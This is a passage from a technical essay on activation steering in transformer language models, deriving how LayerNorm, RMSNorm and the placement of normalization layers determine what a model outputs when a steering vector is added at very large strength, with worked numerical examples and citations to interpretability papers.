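Even in GPT-2 XL, where mean subtraction removes 4% of the activation's squared length, the activation gets only about 2% shorter. Gupta and colleagues conclude that mean subtraction is redundant at inference, and the measurements from these seven models support that conclusion.

Their explanation is that any two directions in a high-dimensional space are likely to be nearly perpendicular, but this doesn't quite fit the spreads. The angle between random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 degrees. The Llama models are well below that, and the two LayerNorm models of the same width are well above it. One possible reason is that a uniform component has no effect on the output of a LayerNorm model, so training does little to keep it small. It may have drifted this way in GPT-2 XL. *Where You Place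 the Norm Matters* (2025) finds that the mean across a layer is zero at initialization, even for networks that combine LayerNorm with ReLU (a function that sets negative inputs to zero). By that analysis, LayerNorm and RMSNorm start out equivalent, and any uniform component must develop during training.

These measurements cover activations, and mean subtraction could remove a somewhat larger share of a steering vector. A difference-of-means vector is usually shorter than the two averages it comes from, so a small uniform component in each average can be a larger part of the difference. Suppose both averages have length 100, with components of 3 and −3 along the uniform vector, and their difference has length 20. The difference then has a uniform component of 6, or 9% of its squared length. This example is pessimistic because a component of 3 is typical of a single token in the smaller LayerNorm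 models, and averaging over many prompts should shrink it. Any component that both averages share cancels in the subtraction, which should help in GPT-2 XL. Even a 9% loss would shorten the vector by only about 5%, which an experimenter could offset with an $\alpha$ about 5% larger. Mean subtraction therefore probably matters very little for ordinary steering vectors.

Mean subtraction may have a separate effect during training. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, trained small image classifiers with LayerNorm and with RMSNorm. The length of the input to the last layer stayed in a narrower range throughout training with LayerNorm than with RMSNorm.

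### What the gain and bias do to the limit

Before the gain, the coordinates of a LayerNorm output always add up to zero. If no gain is zero, the final output $z$ therefore satisfies

$$\sum_i\frac{z_i-b_i}{g_i}=0$$

This equation describes a hyperplane. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, shows that every LayerNorm output lies where this hyperplane intersects the ellipsoid. RMSNorm outputs can lie anywhere on their own ellipsoid.

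LayerNorm outputs therefore never vary along the inverse-gain vector, whose coordinates are $1/g_i$, whatever steering vector is added and at whatever strength. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, tested this prediction on 14 language and vision models with between 160 million and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model random weights and found the direction along which the output of its final normalization layer varied least. This direction matched the inverse-gain vector in all nine LayerNorm models, with a cosine of at least 0.9999, and in none of the five RMSNorm models. The trained LayerNorm models had further directions with even less variation, but those come from training, not from the LayerNorm formula.

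The bias makes the limits for positive and negative steering asymmetric around zero. With $s = \sqrt d\,\frac{Pv}{|Pv|}\odot g$, the output tends to $b+s$ as $\alpha\to\infty$ and to $b-s$ as $\alpha\to-\infty$. These limits are mirror images around $b$, the centre of the ellipsoid in Kan and colleagues' equation. Under RMSNorm, the two limits are exact opposites.

With a bias of $(0.5, 0, 0, 0)$ added to the four-number example, positive steering leads to $(2.23, -0.58, -0.58, -0.58)$, with length 2.45, and negative steering leads to $(-1.23, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58)$, with length 1.59. Without the bias, both lengths would be 2.

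We can infer little about behaviour from this asymmetry. The bias adds the same offset at every steering strength, including zero, and the next weight matrix turns it into another constant offset. Later non-linear functions can also respond differently to an input and its opposite. In Llama 2, whose RMSNorm has no bias, adding and subtracting Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector had effects in the same direction. So a difference between positive and negative steering is not evidence that the LayerNorm bias caused it.

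### Uniform components in the two kinds of model

Adding 10 to every coordinate of $h=(9,1,3,3)$ gives $(19,11,13,13)$. LayerNorm subtracts the new mean of 14 and returns the same output as for $h$, about $(1.67,-1,-0.33,-0.33)$. The RMSNorm output changes from $(1.80,0.20,0.60,0.60)$ to about $(1.33,0.77,0.91,0.91)$.

In a pre-norm LayerNorm model, the added 10s stay in the residual stream, but every component reads the stream through a LayerNorm, which removes them. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* that adding a different multiple of the uniform vector at every block would not change the model's output.

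In an RMSNorm model, a uniform component behaves like any other. It usually lengthens the activation, which shrinks everything else after normalization, and it can also directly affect the output of the next weight matrix. For one row $w$ of that matrix, the response to the uniform component is proportional to $\sum_i w_i g_i$, where $g$ is the RMSNorm gain. There is no general reason for training to make this sum zero. A uniform steering vector therefore saturates in the usual way, with the normalized activation approaching $g$ as the steering strength grows.

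### Turning a LayerNorm model into an RMSNorm model

Because the mean of the stream has no effect in a pre-norm LayerNorm model, one can remove it in advance and replace every LayerNorm with the cheaper RMSNorm. Jiang and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Subtract the mean from each embedding, so that the stream starts with mean zero.
2. In the last weight matrix of each sublayer, subtract from every column its own mean, and do the same to that layer's offset vector. The sublayer then adds only vectors with mean zero.
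3. Replace each LayerNorm with RMSNorm.

Steps 1 and 2 keep the mean of the stream at zero, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result for a vector with mean zero, so step 3 changes nothing. Step 2 replaces the weight matrix $A$ with $PA$, which subtracts each column's mean, so a column $(3,1,1,1)$ becomes $(1.5,-0.5,-0.5,-0.5)$. The gain and bias don't affect this result because they can merge into the weight matrix that follows.

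The new model computes the same function as the original, apart from rounding, and needs no retraining. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, it ran up to 10% faster. They also show that one coordinate of the stream is redundant, since it must equal minus the sum of the others. A pre-norm LayerNorm model with $d$ coordinates is therefore equivalent to a model with $d-1$.

Guo and colleagues extended the method to other network designs. Their algorithm traces the input of each LayerNorm back to the layers that produced it. Adding zero-mean vectors or multiplying them by a number keeps the mean at zero, so the search continues past these operations until it reaches linear layers, whose weights it can centre. A ReLU or softmax on the path would prevent the conversion. Every LayerNorm in GPT-2, BERT, ViT, Phi, BLOOM and OPT could be converted. In the language models they timed, the conversion cut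 running time by 2% to 12% without changing the outputs.

Anyone steering a converted model has to centre the steering vector as well, because adding $\alpha v$ to the original model corresponds to adding $\alpha Pv$ to the converted one. If an experimenter adds the raw $v=(3,1,1,1)$ instead, the RMSNorm layers do not remove its mean, and three of the four coordinates of the limit have the wrong sign. A difference-of-means vector computed from the converted model's own activations needs no centring, because those activations already have mean zero.

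## What does the whole model output once the added vector dominates?

If the experimenter steers every token, the logits approach fixed values as $\alpha$ grows. These values depend on the direction of $v$, the final normalization layer and the unembedding, but not on the prompt. The attention and MLP sublayers after the steered layer may still amplify the added vector, partly cancel it or restore some of the context it obscured, but their effect on the logits becomes negligible once $\alpha$ is large enough.

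### Why huge coefficients can be harmless

Experimenters noticed that very strong steering doesn't always ruin GPT-2 XL's output. One of their vectors, about weddings, worked at a coefficient of 2,000 but not at 100, and they didn't know why. Ulisse Mini, who co-wrote *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, addressed the general question of why huge coefficients are "sometimes okay" in a 2023 forum comment.

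Mini added a very large vector at layer 20 of the model's 48 layers, at two early token positions, and looked at the length of the residual stream at every position. He explains that each later block reads a normalized copy of the stream, so its output has an ordinary size. Adding that output to an enormous stream barely changes the stream's direction, so the final LayerNorm returns almost what it would return for the added vector alone. Attention also reads normalized copies, so the other tokens receive a version of the vector that has an ordinary size.

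To check this, Mini used the tuned lens, a set of trained probes that turn the residual stream at any layer into a next-token prediction. At the two steered positions, the blocks after layer 20 barely changed the prediction. This was one informal test, but the argument applies to any pre-norm model. It explains why a coefficient of 2,000 need not do more damage than one of 1,000, but not why 100 failed.

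### Following the vector to the last layer

Proposition 4.1 in Taimeskhanov et al. makes the argument exact for a pre-norm transformer steered at every token position. Other placements of the normalization need separate treatment. The proof has three steps.

**Unroll the stream.** Let $h$ be the stream at the steered layer, and let $F_k$ be everything that block $k$ adds to it, from attention and the MLP together. Each block only adds, so the stream after the last block is

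$$h_L = h+\alpha v+R(\alpha),\qquad R(\alpha)=\sum_{k} F_k$$

where the sum runs over the blocks after the steering. This is exact. All the reactions of later sublayers to the steering are in $R(\alpha)$, including any attempt to cancel it.

**The later outputs are bounded.** The proof requires $R(\alpha)$ to stay below some fixed size however large $\alpha$ gets. Every sublayer receives the stream through a normalization layer, so its input always lies on the ellipsoid described earlier. This ellipsoid is closed and bounded, and attention and MLP sublayers are continuous functions of their inputs, so each sublayer's output has a maximum length. That maximum depends on the sublayer's weights but not on $\alpha$. Since $R(\alpha)$ is a sum of finitely many of these outputs, it is also bounded.

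The length of an attention head's output is bounded. The head multiplies each token's normalized activation by a matrix to get a value vector, then takes a weighted average of the value vectors. An average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, so even a very long prompt doesn't raise the bound. An MLP's output is also bounded, because the MLP applies fixed matrices and a fixed non-linear function to a vector of limited length.

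Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many MLPs, violate the continuity assumption, because a tiny change in the input can switch a token to a different MLP. The bound still holds because there are finitely many MLPs and each has its own maximum.

**Take the limit.** As $\alpha$ grows, $h+R(\alpha)$ stays bounded while $\alpha v$ doesn't, so the direction of the sum approaches that of $v$. Hence

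$$\text{logits}(\alpha)=W\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h+\alpha v+R(\alpha)\big)\;\longrightarrow\;W\,\mathrm{Norm}(v)$$

For $\alpha\to-\infty$, the limit is $W\,\mathrm{Norm}(-v)$. The vector must be nonzero at every position (for LayerNorm, after mean subtraction).

A model can undo moderate steering but not extreme steering. Later sublayers might write something close to $-\alpha v$ when $\alpha v$ is short, but if their combined output can't exceed a length of, say, 500, they can't cancel a vector of length 5,000.

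The limit also doesn't depend on the steered layer. Adding the same $v$ at layer 5 or layer 30 leads to the same final logits in this limit, because the later sublayers no longer contribute anything noticeable. Ordinary steering probably relies on those sublayers much more. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which studies steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning, steering Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at almost any layer before the last shifted the final activations in a similar direction, while steering at the last layer gave a qualitatively different shift. If the vectors for different layers are not copies of each other, the layers in between must be converting them into that common shift.

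Once the added vector dominates, the model's output is a direct readout of that vector, similar to the logit lens, which compares an activation with the rows of the unembedding to see which tokens it favours. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* lists "To", "So" and "For" among the top ten tokens for the last-layer vector of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A vector from a middle layer may give a less sensible list because it served to influence later layers rather than to pick a word.

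### How fast the output converges

Proposition 4.1 gives no rate of convergence, but a short derivation supplies one. Suppose the length of $h+R(\alpha)$ is never more than $C$. Write $e=h+R(\alpha)$ and $x=\alpha v+e$, with $\alpha$ positive. Then

$$\left|\frac{x}{|x|}-\frac{v}{|v|}\right|\;\le\;\frac{\big|\,|x|-\alpha|v|\,\big|}{\alpha|v|}+\frac{|e|}{\alpha|v|}\;\le\;\frac{2C}{\alpha|v|}$$

The two terms come from dividing $x$ by $\alpha|v|$ instead of by its own length. The first is the error from using the wrong length, and the second is the error from the extra vector $e$. Each is at most $C/(\alpha|v|)$, because adding $e$ to $\alpha v$ changes its length by at most $|e|$.

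With $C=100$ and $\alpha|v|=1{,}000$, the final direction is within 0.2 of the direction of $v$, an angle of at most 11.5 degrees. The true worst case is about 5.7 degrees. Making $\alpha$ ten times larger reduces the distance bound to 0.02. The final gain and the unembedding are fixed linear maps, so the bound on the logit error is also proportional to $1/\alpha$. For LayerNorm, the same derivation works after subtracting each vector's mean from it.

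The influence of a single later sublayer on the final normalized activation also falls as $1/\alpha$, because the sublayer's output has a fixed maximum length while the root mean square of the stream grows with $\alpha$. This rate follows from the bound on RMSNorm's sensitivity in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*.

For one normalization layer, the original share was about $|h|/(\alpha|v|)$ at high strength. The whole-model bound has the same form but replaces $|h|$ with $C$, which can be much larger because it includes everything that later blocks add. For example, if $h$ has length 50 at the steered layer and $\alpha|v|=500$, the relative strength there is 10, and the next sublayer's input is within about 6 degrees of $v$. But if later sublayers bring $h+R(\alpha)$ to length 500, it is as long as the added vector by the final normalization. If the two are perpendicular, the final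 activation is still 45 degrees away from $v$. The next layer's input can therefore saturate at a much lower steering strength than the logits do.

#### The prompt disappears before the output settles

When the experimenter adds the same vector $v$ at every position, $R(\alpha)$ also approaches a limit in an ordinary pre-norm model without expert switching. Each stream points almost exactly along $v$, so each later sublayer receives nearly the same input for every token of every prompt. The value vectors in an attention head all become identical, so their weighted average is that same vector, even if the attention weights still differ between tokens.

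The later sublayers therefore end up writing the same total, $R^*$, for every prompt. This total pulls the final direction slightly away from $v$, but by the same amount for all prompts. Two prompts then differ only through their original activations, $h_A$ and $h_B$, and at large $\alpha$ their final directions are roughly

$$\frac{|h_A-h_B|}{\alpha|v|}$$

apart, or less if part of the difference lies along $v$. Say that both activations have length 50 and are perpendicular to each other and to $v$, and that $R^*$ has length 450 and is perpendicular to all of them. With $\alpha|v|=5{,}000$, the two final directions are about 0.014 apart, while each is still about 0.09 from $v$. So the output can lose nearly all trace of the prompt while it is still changing with $\alpha$. The estimate assumes that the later sublayers don't greatly magnify the small differences left in their inputs.

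### What the limiting distribution looks like

Suppose a vocabulary has only three words, with these unembedding rows:

- "sweet": $(2,0,0,0)$
- "joyful": $(0,0,-2,0)$
- "happy": $(0,1,-1,0)$

The earlier vector $v=(3,3,-9,-1)$ now serves as a joy vector. Let $h=(9,1,3,3)$, as before, for the prompt "The dessert was", and $h=(1,9,3,3)$ for "The children were". All gains are 1, and the experimenter adds $\alpha v$ just before the final RMSNorm, so $R$ is zero. The table lists the probabilities of "sweet", "joyful" and "happy", in that order.

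| $\alpha$ | After "The dessert was" | After "The children were" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.29, 0.06, 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.76, 0.14, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.26, 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10, 0.68, 0.22 | 0.07, 0.67, 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.07, 0.71, 0.22 | 0.07, 0.71, 0.22 |
| limit | 0.07, 0.72, 0.22 | 0.07, 0.72, 0.22 |

Without steering, the model expects a sweet dessert and happy children. At $\alpha=100$, the two predictions agree to two decimal places.

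The limiting logits are 1.2 for "sweet", 3.6 for "joyful" and 2.4 for "happy". "Joyful" is therefore $e^{1.2}\approx3.3$ times as likely as "happy" in the limit, and increasing $\alpha$ cannot raise the ratio above that value. "Sweet" still has a probability of 0.07, although the joy vector gives it the lowest logit.

#### What would happen without the rescaling

Now suppose the final layer always divided by 5, the root mean square of the unsteered activations. At $\alpha=0$, the output is the same as with RMSNorm. Each unit of $\alpha$ then adds 1.2 to the logit of "sweet", 3.6 to "joyful" and 2.4 to "happy", however large $\alpha$ gets. After "The dessert was", the probability of "joyful" reaches 0.99999 by $\alpha=10$. The probability of "happy" rises from 0.02 to 0.09 at $\alpha=2$ and then falls toward zero, while with RMSNorm it settles at 0.22.

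Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this rise and fall is typical in their simplified model, which has no normalization. They define a token's log-odds $M(z)$ as the average logarithm of its probability in the texts that show the concept, minus the same average for the texts that don't. Steering multiplies the probability of each token $z$ by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. As $\alpha$ grows, tokens with intermediate log-odds gain probability and then lose it to tokens with higher log-odds. In the limit, only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep any probability. If several tie, they share it in the same proportions as before steering, so a little of the prompt's influence can remain.

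*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reaches the same kind of unlimited growth from different assumptions. It treats an activation as a sum of nearly perpendicular concept vectors and assumes that the model reads out a concept along that concept's own vector. The log-odds between a concept and its alternative then rise by a constant amount per unit of steering strength. With a final normalization layer, the log-odds between tokens $i$ and $j$ level off at

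$$(w_i-w_j)\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(v)$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are their rows of $W$. A linear rise can therefore be a good description of weak steering and still fail for strong steering.

The output can become practically certain even though the logits stop growing. Suppose a model uses RMSNorm with 4,096 coordinates, so the normalized activation has length 64 before the gain, and the difference between two tokens' unembedding rows, with the gain included, has length 1. If the cosine between this difference and $v$ is 0.05, the limiting logit gap is 3.2, and the favoured token is about 25 times as likely as the other. A cosine of 0.2 makes the gap 12.8 and the ratio about 360,000. The concentration of the limiting distribution depends on how well $v$ aligns with particular tokens, and it can differ a lot between two vectors for the same concept.

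The most likely token often expresses the concept, but it doesn't have to. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the most likely next tokens for a medical vector at $\alpha=200$ included "cardiovascular" and "clinical". Under RMSNorm, negative steering changes the sign of every limiting logit. This reverses the ranking of the whole vocabulary, so the token ranked last under positive steering with $v$ becomes the most likely. In the three-word example, that token is "sweet", which isn't the opposite of joy.

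#### Why the cross-entropy levels off

Cross-entropy is a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of the text, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Once the output distribution $q$ no longer depends on the prompt, the cross-entropy becomes

$$-\sum_z f(z)\log q(z)$$

where $f(z)$ is the frequency of token $z$ in the text. This number doesn't depend on $\alpha$. It is also finite, because finite logits give every token some probability.

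Suppose the correct continuations are "sweet" for the dessert and "happy" for the children, and that the two prompts are equally common. The cross-entropy is 0.23 without steering and 2.13 in the limit. A model that gave each word a probability of 0.5 regardless of the prompt would have a cross-entropy of 0.69, the lowest possible for a prompt-independent distribution. A strongly steered model normally does worse because it favours the concept's words over the common ones. With the fixed divisor of 5, the cross-entropy would instead reach about 176 at $\alpha=100$ and keep rising by 1.8 per unit of $\alpha$.

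A plateau in cross-entropy is more informative than one in a concept score, because the softmax alone can flatten a concept score at 1. In the model without normalization, the cross-entropy keeps growing despite the softmax, unless every token in the text is among those with the highest log-odds.

#### What the generated text looks like

If the experimenter also steers each newly generated token, earlier tokens no longer affect later ones, and every output token is an independent draw from the same distribution $q$. In the example, about 72% of the words would be "joyful", in no grammatical order. Always picking the most likely token would produce "joyful" at every step. A judge that looks only for the concept could still give this text full marks if the top tokens express it.

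### Steering only one position

All of this assumes that the vector is present at every position. If the experimenter adds it at position $j$ only, the other streams stay at their usual size and keep their own content. They can see the vector only through attention. For a token at position $i$, the output of one attention head is

$$\sum_{t\le i} a_{it}\,B\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the stream at position $t$, $B$ is the head's matrix for turning a normalized activation into an output, and the attention weights $a_{it}$ are positive and add up to 1. As $\alpha$ grows, the contribution from position $j$ approaches $a_{ij}\,B\,\mathrm{Norm}(v)$, with $a_{ij}$ settling at a limit of its own. The head passes on the direction of $v$ at an ordinary size, and the rest of its output still comes from the other tokens.

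The weight $a_{ij}$ is also bounded, and it need not be large. A head computes it from a score that compares the two tokens' normalized activations, which are bounded, so the score is bounded too. Suppose the head can attend to five tokens and the other four have a score of 0.

- If the steered token's score approaches 2, it gets 65% of the attention.
- If the score approaches 0, it gets 20%.
- If the score approaches −3, it gets about 1%, and the head's output hardly changes.

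Another forum user concluded from Mini's explanation that a huge coefficient should still allow reasonable completions if later positions don't need the values in the modified streams. Mini agreed, provided "don't need" meant that the modified positions had low attention scores.

The effect on later tokens also levels off, because the vector they receive has stopped changing. The level depends on the prompt, since each later token combines this fixed signal with its own content. Tokens before position $j$ are unaffected, because a token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The curve can therefore be flat at high $\alpha$ while the model still uses nearly the whole prompt.

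How much harm this does depends on the position.

- **An early prompt token.** The output at that position is a prediction of the next prompt token, which the experimenter already has and doesn't use. Later tokens lose access to what the steered stream contained, but only from the steered layer onward.
- **The last prompt token.** The first generated word comes directly from this position, so it follows $W\,\mathrm{Norm}(v)$ and ignores the prompt. If the experimenter doesn't steer the generated tokens, the following words can attend to the rest of the prompt as usual.
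- **Every prompt token but no generated ones.** The first generated word again ignores the prompt. From the steered layer onward, later words find the same direction at every prompt position. They can still pick up the prompt's content in the blocks before that layer, which the steering never touches.

When the vector is added at all prompt tokens, the steered layer affects the generated text even though the limiting logits don't depend on it. Generated tokens can attend to the original prompt only in the layers before the steered one, so steering at layer 2 leaves them almost no access to it, while steering at layer 20 leaves them 20 layers.

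Massive activations show that a model can work well when one vector dominates at one position. In the models that Shi and colleagues and Sun and colleagues studied, later layers receive a nearly constant vector at that position, yet the prompt's other tokens keep their content and the model stays fluent. However, these models developed their massive activations during training, so the rest of the network has adapted to that particular direction, but not to a steering vector at the same position.

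The first token could be a bad place to add a huge vector. It is often an attention sink, so a vector strong enough to overpower its massive activation would replace an input that many heads normally rely on. The early GPT-2 XL method can avoid this problem by accident. It subtracts the activations of two prompts position by position, so if both prompts start with the same token, the difference at that position is exactly zero and the first token's activation stays the same at any coefficient.

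## How does the limit depend on where the normalization sits?

In pre-norm models, the limiting logits are $W\,\mathrm{Norm}(v)$ because every sublayer reads a normalized copy of the stream, which bounds its output, and the stream is normalized once more just before the unembedding. In some designs that put the normalization elsewhere, a sublayer reads the steering vector at full size, and in one, the vector's length disappears after a single sublayer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved the limit for pre-norm models. The limits for the other designs are derived here from their block equations, not taken from a paper.

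### Five designs and two meanings of "post-norm"

Let $F$ stand for one sublayer, either attention or MLP. Five designs update the stream as follows.

| Design | New stream | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | $h+F(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$ | Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 |
| Post-norm | $\mathrm{Norm}(h+F(h))$ | the 2017 transformer, BERT |
| Input and output normalization | $h+\mathrm{Norm}(F(\mathrm{Norm}(h)))$ | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 |
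| Output-only normalization | $h+\mathrm{Norm}(F(h))$ | OLMo 2, OLMo 3 |
| Dynamic Tanh | $h+F(\mathrm{DyT}(h))$ | experimental models |

The term "post-norm" is ambiguous because some papers also apply it to Gemma. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) uses it for Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1, but notes that the classic design is different. These models normalize a sublayer's output before adding it to the stream, and they never rescale the stream itself. Classic post-norm, which BERT uses, rescales the sum of the stream and the sublayer's output. A large steering vector therefore stays large in Gemma's stream but shrinks to ordinary size in BERT's.

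A second confusion is over whether OLMo 2 normalizes the inputs of its sublayers. Its technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), says that it normalizes the outputs instead. But *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which coined that name for designs that normalize both the input and the output of each sublayer, counts OLMo 2 among them, and so do Kan and colleagues. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes OLMo 3 as keeping OLMo 2's output-only normalization.

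A small example shows how differently the five designs treat the same steering. The stream starts at $h=(1.8,0.2,0.6,0.6)$, and adding $100v$, with $v=(3,3,-9,-1)$ as before, gives $(301.8,\ 300.2,\ -899.4,\ -99.4)$. The next sublayer is an MLP with one neuron. If the third coordinate of its input is negative, the neuron outputs the absolute value of that coordinate, which would cancel it. The normalization is RMSNorm with all gains equal to 1.

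| Design | What the MLP reads | What it adds to coordinate 3 | New stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | (0.60, 0.60, −1.80, −0.20) | 1.8 | (301.8, 300.2, −897.6, −99.4) |
| Post-norm | (301.8, 300.2, −899.4, −99.4) | 899.4 | (1.38, 1.37, 0, −0.45) |
| Input and output normalization | (0.60, 0.60, −1.80, −0.20) | 2.0 | (301.8, 300.2, −897.4, −99.4) |
| Output-only normalization | (301.8, 300.2, −899.4, −99.4) | 2.0 | (301.8, 300.2, −897.4, −99.4) |
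| Dynamic Tanh | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.0 | (301.8, 300.2, −898.4, −99.4) |

Only the post-norm MLP cancels the coordinate. With output-only normalization, the MLP computes the right correction, 899.4, but the normalization then shrinks it to 2.

### Pre-norm

In pre-norm, the next sublayer's input approaches $\mathrm{Norm}(v)$ as $\alpha$ grows. The term $\alpha v$ stays in the residual stream to the end, and later sublayer outputs are too small relative to it to change the stream's direction. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) gives the same kind of bound for a case without steering, where the large vector is a token embedding and the model adds a position embedding to it. By the formula for the original share, increasing the token embedding's norm reduces the position signal that remains after normalization.

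The limit requires the final normalization. Nguyen and Salazar (2019), in *Transformers without Tears*, point out that a pre-norm model needs this extra layer to give its outputs a suitable scale. Without it, the logits would keep growing with $\alpha$ even after every sublayer's input had stopped changing.

### Post-norm

In a post-norm model, steering a block's output adds the vector after the block's last normalization, so the next sublayer receives $h+\alpha v$ unnormalized. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) observes that attention normally receives vectors of bounded norm in both pre-norm and post-norm models. Steering a post-norm model in this way removes that bound for one sublayer.

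The MLP is the easier case. Yang and colleagues note that an MLP with ReLU and no offsets scales with its input, so doubling the input doubles the output. Offsets become negligible when the input is very large. Let $F_0$ be the MLP without its offsets. Dividing the sum by $\alpha$, which the normalization ignores, gives

$$\mathrm{Norm}\big(h+\alpha v+F(h+\alpha v)\big)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathrm{Norm}\big(v+F_0(v)\big)$$

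The steering effect therefore plateaus within one sublayer. The direction of the limit includes that sublayer's response to $v$, and the stream returns to its ordinary length. In the example, $v+F_0(v)$ is $(3,3,0,-1)$, and normalizing it gives the limit $(1.38, 1.38, 0, -0.46)$.

If $F_0(v) = -v$, the MLP removes the steering vector at any strength. With $v=(0,0,-9,0)$, the neuron in the example sets the third coordinate to zero, and the new stream is $(1.89, 0.21, 0, 0.63)$ whether $\alpha$ is 100 or a million. The other three coordinates keep their original proportions. A pre-norm model can't do this, because its sublayers receive normalized input and their output doesn't grow in proportion to the added vector's length. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a trained network, but partial cancellation could well happen.

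Gated MLPs such as SwiGLU, which OLMo 2 and many other recent models use, behave differently. SwiGLU multiplies two linear functions of the input after passing one of them through a smooth gate, so its output grows as $\alpha^2$, faster than the steering vector itself. In a post-norm model with this kind of MLP, $v$ would become negligible in the sum, and the limit would contain only the MLP's response to $v$.

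#### Attention at full size

Attention is usually the next sublayer when an experimenter steers a block's output. If every token carries the same large vector, all the value vectors in a head are nearly $\alpha$ times the same thing, so the attention weights make little difference. Writing $B_k$ for head $k$'s matrix from input to output, the new stream approaches

$$\mathrm{Norm}\Big(v+\sum_k B_k v\Big)$$

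The difference between two tokens' attention scores contains a term proportional to $\alpha$, so as $\alpha$ grows, the softmax puts nearly all its weight on one token (unless there is a tie). A lemma in Yang and colleagues' *Transformer Cookbook* bounds the total difference between the softmax weights and weights that are all on the top-scoring token by $2ne^{-\gamma}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is the gap between the best score and the next. With 100 tokens and a gap of 10, the bound is 0.009.

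When only one token is steered, the attention score that another token assigns to it grows in proportion to $\alpha$, with a sign that depends on the head and on the attending token. If the sign is negative, the head's attention weight on the steered token soon falls to almost zero as $\alpha$ increases. If it is positive, the weight approaches one, and the head adds a vector of length proportional to $\alpha$ to the attending token's stream. The next normalization then shrinks the stream's earlier contents to almost nothing.

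In post-norm, a single head with a positive score for the steered token is enough for a large steering vector to overwhelm another token's content. If the signs of the scores were random in a model with 12 heads, only about one in 4,096 of the tokens able to attend to the steered one would be unaffected. In pre-norm, the other tokens receive the vector at an ordinary size and keep their own content. Adding the vector between attention and the MLP avoids the problem in post-norm. The MLP works on each token separately, so the next normalization shrinks the vector before attention carries it to other tokens.

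#### What later layers can still change

Once the stream is back to ordinary length, later sublayers process it as they would any other activation. If $G$ stands for everything after the first normalization, the limiting logits are

$$W\,G\big(\mathrm{Norm}(v+F_0(v))\big)$$

when the experimenter steers every token just before an MLP. (For attention, $\sum_k B_kv$ replaces $F_0(v)$.) They don't depend on the prompt, as in pre-norm, but they do depend on the steered layer, and comparing $v$ with the rows of the unembedding no longer predicts them.

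The direct contribution of $v$ also fades with depth. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) analyses the backward gradient through the shortcut, the path that carries $h$ past each sublayer. Each normalization weakens the gradient by a factor of about $\sqrt2$, because it rescales the sum of two vectors of similar length. This makes gradients vanish in deep post-norm models, whereas Yang and colleagues attribute post-norm's instability to exploding gradients. The same arithmetic applies in the forward direction. If each sublayer adds a vector perpendicular to the stream and equally long, the part of the stream that came directly from the steered activation shrinks to $2^{-k/2}$ of its original length after $k$ sublayers. After ten sublayers, 3% remains, so the steering acts almost entirely through what the sublayers computed from it.

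A post-norm model can recover the prompt after strong steering. Suppose we steer only the last prompt token of a text-generating model. In pre-norm, that token's stream points along $v$ through the final layer when $\alpha$ is large, so the first generated word doesn't depend on the prompt. In post-norm, the first normalization also removes nearly all of the token's original content. But earlier tokens can't attend to the steered token, so their streams still contain the prompt. Later attention sublayers can bring that content back into the steered token's stream at full strength, so the first word can depend on the prompt however large $\alpha$ is.

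In post-norm, the relative strength of a given $\alpha$ also varies less across layers. Ignoring the gain and bias, the stream has length $\sqrt d$ after every normalization, so the relative strength at any layer is roughly $\alpha|v|/\sqrt d$. In BERT-base, where $d = 768$, an added vector of length 28 has a relative strength of about 1 at any layer.

#### Adding the vector just before the normalization

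An experimenter can instead add the vector to a sublayer's output, before the normalization. The new stream is then

$$\mathrm{Norm}\big(h+F(h)+\alpha v\big)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathrm{Norm}(v)$$

This is the single-layer limit from earlier, with $h+F(h)$ in place of $h$. No sublayer receives the vector at full size, so the response $F_0(v)$ is absent and the vector can't overwrite other tokens. The next sublayer receives $\mathrm{Norm}(v)$, as in pre-norm, but here the stream itself is also $\mathrm{Norm}(v)$, so later sublayers can change its direction as easily as that of any other activation. In a post-norm model, two experiments that report the same layer and the same $\alpha$ can therefore have different limits if they added the vector on opposite sides of the normalization.

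Chen and Wei's own architecture, Keel, falls between post-norm and pre-norm. It normalizes the sublayer's input as well as the sum, and it multiplies the shortcut by the number of sublayers, $m$:

$$h_{\text{next}}=\mathrm{Norm}\big(m\,h+F(\mathrm{Norm}(h))\big)$$

Models of this kind have been trained with more than 1,000 layers. If an experimenter adds $\alpha v$ to $h$, the sublayer's output stays bounded, so the new stream approaches $\mathrm{Norm}(v)$ as $\alpha$ grows. Later sublayers can turn the stream away from this direction. With $m=128$ and outputs about as long as the stream, each sublayer turns it by at most about 0.45 degrees. A hundred sublayers turn it by roughly 4.5 degrees if they push in unrelated directions, and by up to 45 degrees if they all push the same way. Keel would therefore preserve a steering direction much better than classic post-norm does, even though it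 is also a post-norm design.

These post-norm limits have not been tested in steering experiments on post-norm models. A good test would be to steer only the last prompt token with a very large $\alpha$. A pre-norm model should then give the same first word for every prompt, while a post-norm model could still give different ones.

### Normalizing the sublayer's output

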